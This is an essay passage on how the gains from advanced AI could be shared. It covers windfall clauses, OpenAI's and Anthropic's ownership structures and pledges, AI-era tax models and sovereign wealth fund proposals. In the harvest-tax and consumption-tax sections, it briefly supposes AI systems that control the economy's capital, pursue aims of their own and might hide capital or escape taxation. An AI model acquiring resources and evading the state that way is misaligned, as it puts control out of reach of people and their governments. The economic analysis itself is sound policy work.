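The most serious weakness for self-improving AI is that the payment depends on reported profit. Suppose a company has $6 trillion in revenue and $1 trillion in ordinary costs. It would normally report a $5 trillion profit and owe $488 billion. If it spends the other $5 trillion on AI research using rented chips, it reports no profit and owes nothing. Its owners have received no cash, but they own a much more capable AI, and they can do the same next year.

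Buying the chips only delays this result. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its useful life, so if chips last five years, buying $5 trillion of them reduces the first year's profit by only $1 trillion. But a company that buys the same amount every year will deduct $5 trillion in the fifth year, and its profit will again be zero.

O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that a company might make unnecessary purchases to lower its profits, and they wanted a schedule under which higher profits always left the company with more money. That removes the reason for waste, but a company in the economic feedback loop could sincerely believe that more chips were its best investment. A rule against sham spending wouldn't apply to those purchases. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted a company that signs to be able to compete with those that don't, and a rule that limited real investment would conflict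 with that aim.

Reported profit can reveal little about how much a company's owners have gained, as Anthropic's accounts show. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's registration for its share sale, describes self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's spending commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. Yet it reported a loss of about $80 billion, because investors held debt they could convert into shares, and the amount Anthropic owed on that debt grew as the shares became more valuable. A simple profit trigger would have counted this as a very bad half-year, even though the owners had become much richer.

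A careful lawyer could exclude that kind of loss from the clause. Reinvestment is harder to exclude, because the company really does spend the money. The clause could base the trigger on the company's market value instead of its profit, although this works only if people trade its shares. Or the company could promise shares at the start, without a trigger. Shareholders gain when the company becomes more valuable, whether or not it reports a profit, and can sell some of their shares to pay for something useful today.

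Shares have a weakness too, because their value depends on buyers expecting the company to pay its owners eventually. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans no dividends, which is normal for a growing company. But a company that no longer needed investors could reinvest forever. Shareholders without enough votes couldn't stop it, so a promise of money is safer if it comes with some control over the company.

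### OpenAI exchanged a cap for a stake

OpenAI once made a promise with a different trigger. After its investors and employees had earned up to a set limit, its non-profit parent would have received the rest. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes two other unusual features, the parent's undisputed control of the business and a duty on managers to put safety before profit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced that it would overhaul this structure. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to intervene.

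OpenAI kept its promise about control but dropped its promise about money when it completed its restructuring in October 2025, after months of scrutiny and concessions (Maginative, *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*). Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, explains in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, at 27%.

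Investors had a strong reason to want the cap gone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the investment company SoftBank could have cut its planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured. A company that needs investors is usually pushed to share its gains, and in this case OpenAI was pushed to share them with investors instead of the public.

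Suppose, for illustration, that investors put in $10 billion under a cap of 100 times their money, so they can receive at most $1 trillion. If their claim grows to $500 billion, the non-profit gets nothing under the cap but would get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If the claim grows to $10 trillion, the non-profit gets $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake. The cap is better for the non-profit once the claim exceeds about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI therefore gave up a promise that would have given the non-profit more after an extreme success, and the Foundation gained a stake that pays in more ordinary cases.

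The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value reaches a certain level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its right to more at $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the figures. This wealth helps people only when the Foundation spends it, and in 2025 the Foundation gave away about $41 million, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it held. That ratio may rise a great deal, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only two months by the end of 2025 and has set aside $25 billion for medical research and protection against AI's risks.

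Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the OpenAI Foundation has a special share that lets it control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. The Foundation can therefore sell shares to pay for its grants without losing that control. Bracy, who campaigned against the restructuring, thinks investors need to know more about the arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale in June 2026, as Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*.

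Ordinary people can't sue to make the Foundation share. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, lost a case accusing Sam Altman of abandoning its original mission. The attorneys general have more power and can act for the public. CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bracy's argument, reports that California's attorney general attached strict conditions to the restructuring and has been investigating OpenAI. It also gives the critic's view that a court might order OpenAI to transfer more shares, because nobody made an independent valuation during the restructuring.

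### What would Anthropic's fund own after a tenfold rise?

Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) that would start with 5% of the company's shares. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic's board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic compares these steps to the growing share awards that technology companies often promise their executives.

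The announcement made the plan subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had already contributed the 846.8 million shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer made with Claude, found no mention of a vote in that filing, so it is unclear whether one took place. The baseline for the steps is now known to be $83, the price per share when Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November.

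The filing measures each 50% step from the previous milestone rather than from the baseline, a point the announcement left unclear. The steps therefore compound, and the board may act when the price has reached 1.5 times the offer price, then 2.25 times, 3.375 times and so on. To prevent a brief jump from counting, the shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their ten-day average must also be above it.

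A tenfold rise passes five milestones, since the fifth is at 7.6 times the offer price and the sixth at 11.4 times. Adding 2% five times to the original 5% suggests a stake of 15%. The true figure is slightly lower because Anthropic would create new shares for the fund, which increases the total number. If the fund starts with 5%, the board adds the full 2% every time, and nothing else changes the number of shares, then after *n* steps the fund owns

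1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ

The table compares the actual rule with steps that all start from the offer price.

| Rise in share price | Steps that compound | Fund's stake | Steps from the offer price | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1 | 6.9% | 1 | 6.9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 14% | 18 | 33% |
| Hundredfold | 11 | 24% | 198 | 98% |

After a tenfold rise in Anthropic's share price, the fund could hold 14% of the company, worth more than $2 trillion. That would be enough for a one-time payment of roughly $260 to each person alive. Each step requires a larger dollar increase in the share price than the last, so the fund's stake grows slowly even if the company becomes far more valuable. The stake would reach half of the company only after 33 steps, when the share price had risen about 650,000-fold. Under the windfall clause, the company would owe half of each extra dollar of profit much sooner,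 once profits exceed a tenth of the world's output, but only if it reports those profits.

These figures also assume that the board always chooses to add shares to the fund, which the filing permits but does not require. A board that no longer needed goodwill could leave the fund's stake at 5%, or slightly less, because the shares sold in November have already diluted it. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

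For now, Anthropic also owns the fund. It set the fund up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it could choose between different forms of giving. Until the board approves other arrangements, Anthropic decides who gets the money, and it can sell or transfer the shares. It has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, and it says it will publish the fund's governance in the coming months. But Anthropic still controls the shares. The fund would be a much stronger promise if Anthropic gave them to an independent charity, as OpenAI did with the Foundation's stake.

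### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Those shares would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, more than the whole fund. Canelakes reports that Anthropic described the pledges in its filing as non-binding, "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't fixed a date, an amount or the recipients. They may have to wait up to a year before selling or giving away most of their shares, so it's too early to criticise them for not having given them away.

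Employees may give more reliably, because they get something in return. About half of the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for every share an employee pledges. Canelakes reports a *TechCrunch* estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of shares, which the company would match with $53 billion. Many plan to use donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money set aside for charity. Donors can't take the money back, but the law sets no deadline for it to reach a working charity.

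These gifts would change who owns Anthropic but not who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, owned jointly by the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to any profit. The public's shares carry the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say in how the joint share is voted.

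The arrangement makes it easier for founders to give away shares, since they don't need them to stay in charge. It also prevents the recipients from using those shares to influence the company. The public benefit fund can't influence it either, because its shares carry no votes. The founders' control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days.

### Could a guardian make the company keep its word?

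Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' control by electing four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Since the board decides whether to enlarge the fund and how to spend its money, the trust may protect the fund better than the fund's own rules do. If the board became reluctant to share, the trustees could elect directors who were more willing. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity and used to help manage GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar.

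The trustees choose their own successors, so neither voters nor the fund's intended beneficiaries can replace trustees who neglect them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic added the trust because it wanted more than this basic legal form provides. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders, and not the other people meant to benefit, can sue over how directors strike that balance.

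The trust may be easy to weaken, too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that large enough majorities of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic hadn't published the thresholds. The share sale has since made the structure clearer, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. For now, the employees can stop the founders from overruling the trust, but if AI replaced most employees, the founders would need to persuade far fewer people.

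An older case shows that a company can distance itself from a guardian that becomes expensive. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that a political dispute involving the brand led to boycotts in 2021. Over the following months, Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive and eventually separated its whole ice-cream business from the rest of the company, after which the board kept its formal role but could no longer cost Unilever money.

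OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are in a stronger position than that board was, because they choose directors of the parent company. But far more money is at stake. The table applies the five questions to each promise.

| Promise | Trigger | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who benefits | Money or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | The company and the distributor, if they agree | The distributor, in court | People everywhere | Money |
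| OpenAI's old cap | Returns above a limit | OpenAI, which removed it in 2025 under official scrutiny | The non-profit and attorneys general | The non-profit's causes | Money |
| OpenAI Foundation | None; it already has its shares | The Foundation, under official supervision | The Foundation and attorneys general | Causes the Foundation chooses | Both |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% set aside; more is optional as the price rises | Anthropic's board | Apparently nobody outside the company | People the board chooses | Money, still inside the company |
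| Founders' pledges | The founders' own decision | Each founder | Nobody | People the founders choose | Money |
| Anthropic's trust | None; it already elects directors | The founders and employees together | The trustees, through their votes | The public, indirectly | Control |

Of the promises these companies have carried out, the OpenAI Foundation's stake is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on profits reaching a set level, a charity owns the shares, and an official outside the company can intervene. Its weakness is that the Foundation, not the public, decides who benefits. The windfall clause would benefit the broadest group and give a clearer right to sue, but it is only a proposal. Even a signed clause could fail if the company chose a friendly distributor who later agreed to lower the rates.

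A stronger promise could combine features of several of these. A company could give shares to an independent body now, under a contract that automatically added more as the company's value grew. The body could have enough votes to demand dividends, and any change to these terms could require the consent of the people who stood to lose from it. The terms would limit the company's freedom, as a binding promise is meant to, and the company would be most willing to accept them while it still wanted something from the public, such as permission to build data centres.

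An advance promise to share a company's gains would work if it gave an independent body a claim that grew with the company's value, and if the company couldn't cancel that claim or make it worthless by reinvesting its profits. Courts would also have to remain able to enforce the claim after the company had beaten its rivals, so even the best private promise would depend on a state stronger than the company.

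## How could a state collect the gains and hand them out?

A state that is stronger than the AI companies can take part of the gains by law, without waiting for the companies to keep a promise, as long as its citizens can still give it a reason to. It then has to find something to tax once machines do most of the work, and hand out the money in a way that a later government can't easily reverse.

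### Why taxes on wages would dry up

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. In the earlier example, a country's income grew from 100 coins to 2,000 while total wages grew from 60 to 100. A 40% tax on wages would raise 24 coins before this growth and 40 after it. As a share of national income, that revenue would fall from 24% to 2%, while many more people might need the state's help.

A higher rate wouldn't close the gap. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that any wage tax can raise. Let *w* be the labour share, and let *h* be the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1% more of their pay. The largest possible revenue, as a share of national income, is

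*w* / (1 + *h* × *w*)

If *h* is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of national income, at a rate of 77%. If the labour share is 5%, it can raise at most 4.9%, at a rate of 98%. The United States now collects about 25% of its output in taxes of all kinds. With *h* still at 0.5, a wage tax could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%.

### Taxing what people spend

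As long as people still buy most of what the economy makes, Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption, for example through a sales tax. Owners of capital would then pay tax when they spent their money, wherever it came from.

A consumption tax also preserves the incentive to invest. Suppose an owner has 100 coins that will double if she invests them. Under a 25% sales tax, she can buy goods worth 80 coins now or 160 later, so waiting still doubles what she can buy. If the state instead takes 40% of her investment return, she can buy goods worth 100 coins now or 160 later. The state collects 40 coins under either tax if she waits, but under the tax on returns, waiting increases what she can buy by only 60%.

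Korinek and Lockwood find that in an economy where nobody works for pay, the state could raise the consumption tax as high as it liked and pay the money back in equal amounts, until everyone's spending was almost the same. High taxes do harm today largely because they discourage paid work, which this economy would not have.

People would evade a consumption tax by bartering, smuggling or making things at home. The resulting waste grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples it. A consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every current American tax, so there is some room before the waste becomes serious. If the state couldn't raise the rate any further, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on the returns to capital and accept that people would invest less.

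Consumption taxes raise little if the owners consume little. Suppose the owners in the country with 2,000 coins spend only 100 of their 1,900 coins on goods and invest the rest in more machines, while workers spend their 100. A 25% sales tax then raises 50 coins, or 2.5% of national income. Korinek and Lockwood think consumption could be this low if a few owners already had all they wanted to buy, or if AI systems came to control the capital and used it for aims of their own. A company can also escape a windfall clause by reinvesting its earnings.

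### How much should people harvest?

At that point the state has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting too much now leaves less to cut later.

In this model, an AI system owns all the capital, and people live entirely on a tax on that capital. Suppose the capital is worth 100 and grows to 120 in a year, after the AI's spending on its own aims. With a 4% tax, the state takes 4.8 for people to spend and leaves 115.2 to grow. The tax applies to the whole 120, not just the 20 of growth, so it takes almost a quarter of the year's gain.

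The best rate depends on people's patience. Let *b* be how much they value satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. If their utility is logarithmic, the best rate is 1 − *b*. Economists often put *b* at about 0.96, which gives a rate of 4%.

With logarithmic utility, this rate depends only on impatience and not on growth, because growth has two effects that cancel exactly. Faster growth is a reason to wait, since money left invested will yield more later. But it also means that people will be richer later and need the extra money less.

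They don't cancel if people's wants fade faster. In Korinek and Lockwood's other example, each doubling of income adds only half as much satisfaction as the doubling before. The best rate then depends on the growth factor too, here 1.2:

1 − √(*b* / 1.2)

This comes to about 11%. People who expect to be much richer in future would rather have more now. The table compares the two rates.

| Years after the first harvest | Harvest at 4% | Harvest at 11% |
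|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 81 | 49 |
| 40 | 1,378 | 183 |

The lower rate gives people less in each of the first 14 harvests, and its total catches up only after about 20 years. A parent who has just lost her job may not want to wait that long, even if waiting would make her grandchildren rich. The choice between 4% and 11% is therefore partly a choice between generations, and economists can't settle it by measuring growth more accurately.

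### What the harvest takes for granted

This model assumes that the AI spends the same fraction of its resources on its own aims at any tax rate, and that it never hides its capital or moves it abroad. It also assumes that growth continues at the same pace forever, with no shortage of land or energy. The model gives no weight to the AI's own welfare, so anyone who thinks such a system could have interests that matter would want to tax it less.

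The boldest assumption is that the state can collect the tax forever from an owner that controls all of the economy's productive capital. In a simple extension of the model, the state has a 5% chance each year of permanently losing the power to tax, and what people live on afterwards doesn't depend on the earlier rate. With logarithmic utility, the state should treat *b* as 0.96 × 0.95, or 0.912, and the best rate rises to about 9%. If the yearly chance is 20%, the best rate is 23%, and the AI's capital shrinks every year.

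So a state that doubts its future strength should collect the gains sooner. It could also save part of what it collects in assets that people own, an option the model leaves out. Those assets would be safe only if the owner that had defeated the tax collector still respected other people's property.

Korinek and Lockwood point out that governments already have a basis for this tax, because company taxes fall on legal entities that aren't people. But companies can usually deduct wear on their machines and interest on their debts, which roughly exempts an ordinary return on capital. To tax AI capital, a state would have to limit those deductions. A non-profit that ran the AI for humanity's benefit wouldn't need a tax to share the gains. In the logarithmic case, it would spend about 4% of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest.

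### Rents, chips, robots or tokens?

Economic rents are the best thing to tax at any stage, because owners don't need them as a reward for producing anything. Land is the traditional example, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio frequencies, satellite orbits and data that nobody else can collect. A tax close to 100% wouldn't reduce the supply of any of these.

AI companies' profits are only partly rent, but in theory a cash-flow tax can separate the rent from the reward for taking a risk. The state refunds a share of every investment and later takes the same share of the revenue. Suppose the rate is 30% and an ordinary return is 10%. A company invests $100 and gets $30 back from the state. If the project brings in $110, the company pays $33 and keeps $77, which is 10% more than the $70 it put in. If the project brings in $300, the state collects $90.

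The state is in effect a partner that pays 30% of the costs and gets 30% of the receipts. It must therefore pay refunds to companies that fail, which voters may dislike. If a successful company reinvests everything, the state keeps paying refunds on the new investment and collects nothing on balance until the company takes money out.

Several other proposals would tax whatever is easiest to see. Korinek and Lockwood sort these proposals by whether they would tax machines or what people buy.

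| Tax | What the state charges for | While people buy most of the output | If AI owners reinvest most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Owning or using chips | Discourages useful investment | Reaches the growing capital |
| Robot tax | Owning robots | Discourages useful investment | Reaches the growing capital |
| Tax on robot services | A robot's work for a household | Works like a sales tax | Misses most of the output |
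| Token tax | AI output that people buy | Works like a sales tax | Misses most of the output |

Korinek and Stiglitz argue, in research cited by Korinek and Lockwood, that a robot tax could also steer companies towards inventions that help workers instead of replacing them. Such steering stops being useful once most work has lost its value.

Tokens are the small pieces of text, often part of a word, that AI companies count when they bill customers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the bill. If the rate is 10% and a household buys $20 worth of tokens, the AI company owes $2 to the country where the household lives. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, as would small AI companies.

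Irwin and colleagues rate this tax as easy to audit and unlikely to harm innovation, but their rating describes the system they hope for more than one a tax office could use now. Under their plan, the company that owns the data centre counts the tokens. If it can't verify the count, it charges a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors look inside the system. They concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems. A developer can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, or secretly run a cheaper model than it reports. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own machines never gets a bill.

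Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a compute tax, partly because efficiency gains would reduce the revenue from a compute tax. If a developer needs half as many calculations to produce the same text, its compute tax falls by half, though the text is just as useful. They say the token tax would stay the same. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but their surcharge is a percentage of the price. If competition leads developers to pass the saving on to customers, the price and the tax both fall by half. AI prices have fallen so quickly that this could be a serious weakness.

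A token tax would miss even more if a company stopped depending on customers. A developer sells no tokens when it uses its best model for its own research, or when it uses the model to design drugs and sells only the drugs. A compute tax would still reach both uses, because large data centres are hard to hide. Token taxes therefore suit a market in which many companies sell AI to the public, but the state would need a compute tax if whoever controlled the AI did not depend on anyone else.

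That tax would slow AI progress if a state introduced it too early. Some people would welcome the slowdown because of AI's dangers, which Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out of their calculation.

### Cash, a fund, or shares of one's own?

A state can use the revenue to pay people or to give them some control over the capital that earns it. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each would give people.

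Universal basic income gives citizens the least control over the companies. They receive money and can vote for politicians who tax the companies, but they have no claim on the companies themselves. They can, however, spend the money as they like. The state might have to forbid people from borrowing against future payments, as the United States does with its public pensions, because otherwise somebody could give up a lifetime's income for a small sum now.

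Trammell and Ho point out that anyone who found a monthly payment too insecure could use it to buy shares or a small farm. Supporters of other schemes therefore have to explain why the state should buy capital on people's behalf. One reason is that people used to living on wages may save too little. Another is that widespread ownership protects other people as well as the owners, by stopping a few people from becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest. Someone deciding whether to buy a share has little reason to consider that benefit to others.

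The main weakness of a basic income is that a government has to raise the money and choose to pay it every year. If the government stops paying, the basic income leaves people with no asset to sell and no votes in any company.

A state can own shares in companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Alaska's fund pays a dividend to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. The state can vote on what a company does as one large shareholder, on behalf of millions of people. It can also invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. It still receives dividends if a company moves abroad, where the state might not be able to tax it.

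Citizens still control the fund only through politicians, who might spend it before an election or use its shareholder votes to reward their friends. Most ways of collecting the gains could make a government more like an oil state's, but a fund also gives the government control of the capital itself.

Universal basic capital avoids that problem by giving the shares to individuals. Companies pay dividends directly to them, and a later government would find the shares as hard to take back as the small farms of South Korea and Taiwan.

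But people can sell their shares. Someone with a sick child may sell hers to a richer neighbour, and after enough such sales, ownership is as concentrated as before. The state could forbid sales, but then she couldn't use her wealth when she most needed it. Somebody also has to provide shares for children born after the handout. Small shareholders rarely organise to vote, so a well-run public fund might give citizens more influence over companies than shares of their own.

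Switches that let citizens shut down the machines they own would give them the most control. Unlike a share, a switch would still work if the courts stopped functioning. The switches would be less dangerous if it took thousands of people to stop anything important, but then they would work only if those people could organise. The owners' AI would also keep designing new machines, and somebody would have to check that they had switches.

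A state could combine these schemes. For example, it could pay a basic income from a fund while slowly transferring some of the fund's shares to citizens. The income would help people immediately, and the shares would give them some protection if a later government stopped the payments.

### Can a state regulate companies that it profits from?

Suppose regulators want to delay an AI model by three months for safety tests, which would reduce the developer's profits by $10 billion. If the state owns half of the company, it loses $5 billion. A finance minister who has promised that money to voters will want the tests to be short.

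Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a state with a large stake would also have an incentive never to let AI companies fail. It might protect them from new competitors or give them contracts they didn't deserve. Citizens could then lose part of their gains to higher prices.

The objection is sound, but it applies to taxes as well as ownership. A state that takes 20% of profits in tax loses as much from the delay as one that receives 20% of profits as a shareholder. Any state that depends on revenue from AI has this conflict of interest, and it gets worse as other revenue disappears. Ownership adds the power to run the company, which can ease or worsen the conflict, since a state with votes on the board could order the safety tests itself or order the company to skip them.

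It would help if one public body held the shares and another handled regulation, with neither controlling the other's budget. Spreading the fund across many industries would also help, because a setback at one AI company would then cost the public less.

### What American politicians and companies have proposed

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), is the most detailed plan for public ownership. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including chip makers and data centre owners. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the state half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Charities' stakes would be halved too, so the OpenAI Foundation's would fall from 26% to 13%.

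The state would receive half of every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes. A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and at most four could belong to one party. The commission's representatives on company boards could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The commission would therefore be both an owner and something like a regulator, though its duty to promote safety may partly offset its interest in dividends.

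The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) argues for the bill on the grounds that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. It estimates that the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 for every American. Since the fund would own half of each company, that payout would equal 2.5% of the companies' total value, less than Korinek and Lockwood's 4%.

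Even so, the companies may not earn enough to fund the payments. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. To pay the public $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount per share. That is more than six times the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic last summer, although the bill also covers some very profitable chip makers.

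The bill's effect on new companies may be a bigger problem. Sanders describes the tax as one-time, and a surprise tax on existing wealth doesn't discourage investment that people have already made. But every new company would have to pay this tax on reaching $200 million in sales. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and investors expect their shares to be worth $150 million. If they also expect the state to take half, their shares are worth only $75 million to them, less than they would put in, so they won't invest. A cash-flow tax avoids this because the state pays its part of the costs, whereas under the bill the state would take half of the company without having paid for any of it.

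The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when the bill was referred to the Senate's finance committee. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

President Trump likes the general idea. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and he has taken public stakes in other technology companies, including 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that nobody had set one up. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies.

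In April, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a more specific version from early July, in which each leading American AI company would put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's. The talks were at an early stage, other companies' views were unclear, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

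OpenAI's 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get roughly $6 a year from its OpenAI stake. The stake could become much more valuable, but at that valuation the payment is too small to serve as an income. The timing also shows the conflict of interest. NBC Palm Springs reports that the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to a few approved partners. A company in that position might offer the government shares for reasons that have little to do with distributing the gains to the public.

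Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on taxes. In a June essay that Roll Call quotes, he argues that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions giving everyone a capital account.

Korinek and Lockwood's analysis suggests that growth alone wouldn't be enough, because income could grow twentyfold while most of it moved out of reach of the taxes governments now rely on. A capital gains tax would also miss some gains, since owners usually pay it only when they sell. Founders who kept their shares and let the company reinvest its profits could become very rich and owe no capital gains tax for decades.

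### Should a state act before it knows how large the gains are?

Nobody knows yet whether AI will replace most workers or just make them somewhat more productive, so a state that acts now could damage a useful industry to solve a problem that never arises. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that high taxes reduce the number of patents and lead innovative companies to move elsewhere. Today's leading AI companies may also lose to companies that don't exist yet, and a fund made up of their shares would then be worth little.

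Korinek and Lockwood answer that uncertainty is a reason to own shares early, because the shares work like insurance. Suppose a state puts 10 coins into a broad fund of AI companies. If AI disappoints, the fund may fall to 5, but people still earn wages and pay tax on them. If AI replaces most workers, the fund may be worth 200, just when wage taxes bring in little. A state that pays the market price shouldn't expect to beat other investors on average, but it gets the money when people need it most.

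A state can wait to collect taxes until there is much to collect. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have reasons to care about citizens, but would consider charging it only once AI profits or economic growth became extraordinary. The law would set out in advance what happens in each case, so lawmakers wouldn't have to guess the size of the gains.

Reported profit would be as weak a trigger for a delayed tax as for a windfall clause. The amount of computing a company owns or labour's share of national income would be safer measures. A tax that starts later also gives companies years to lobby for its repeal, with more money each year. Shares that the public already holds don't have this weakness, since companies would have to persuade a government to give them back.

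A state that waits to act may lose the power to collect the gains, because they would become clear at about the time when their owners might no longer need the state's permission for anything. Without that risk, waiting would be better. The risk is a strong reason to establish broad public ownership and pass tax laws early, but a much weaker reason to charge high taxes now. Meanwhile, governments could improve their sales taxes and learn to identify rents, which would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

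A state could collect the gains and hand them out if it owned part of the capital or could tax it directly, even when the owners reinvested everything. It would need to secure that claim while it could still enforce it. Its citizens would also need to hold some of the wealth in a form that neither the companies nor a later government could easily take back. Even then, the state would owe nothing to people living elsewhere.

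## How would people in other countries get a share?

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and most of them also live outside China, the only other country with leading AI developers. A government spends taxes mainly on its own residents, and a public fund normally pays dividends to its country's citizens. For example, Bernie Sanders's bill for an American AI fund would pay dividends only to people in America, although the text published by his office declares that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity".

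The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. A payout of 4% a year would be $280 billion, which is about $820 for each US resident or $34 for each person in the world. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $34 is about eleven days' income.

If the fund became 100 times as valuable, the same payout would give $82,000 to each American or $3,400 to each person in the world. Sending a tenth of it abroad would then provide about $360 a year for each person elsewhere and leave Americans with almost $74,000 each. Sharing across borders would therefore become cheap, but the decision would rest with American voters, who would be giving up the money.

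### Could AI make whole countries poorer?

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could leave some countries worse off than before, even while the world as a whole gets richer. In one of their models, poor countries have only labour to sell, and rich countries combine it with capital. If *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *a* is capital's share of income, world output is

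*K*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ

Automation raises *a*, the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 of labour, and *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output rises from 132 to 141, but labour's income falls from 79 to 71. A country that earns income only from labour loses about 11% of it, even though world output rises 7%. If the world had 1,000 units of capital instead, labour would be so scarce that the same change in *a* would raise its pay by about 5%.

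More investment could eventually reverse the loss if land and minerals didn't run short. If the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could tax the winners and compensate the losers without waiting for that. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no international body can do this between countries, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens.

The poorest countries can least afford such a loss. Suppose a country has little farmland, so it sells shirts abroad to buy food. A worker sews $10 worth of shirts a day, and her family's food costs $6. If automated factories abroad halve the price of shirts, the same day's work brings in $5, which is less than the food costs.

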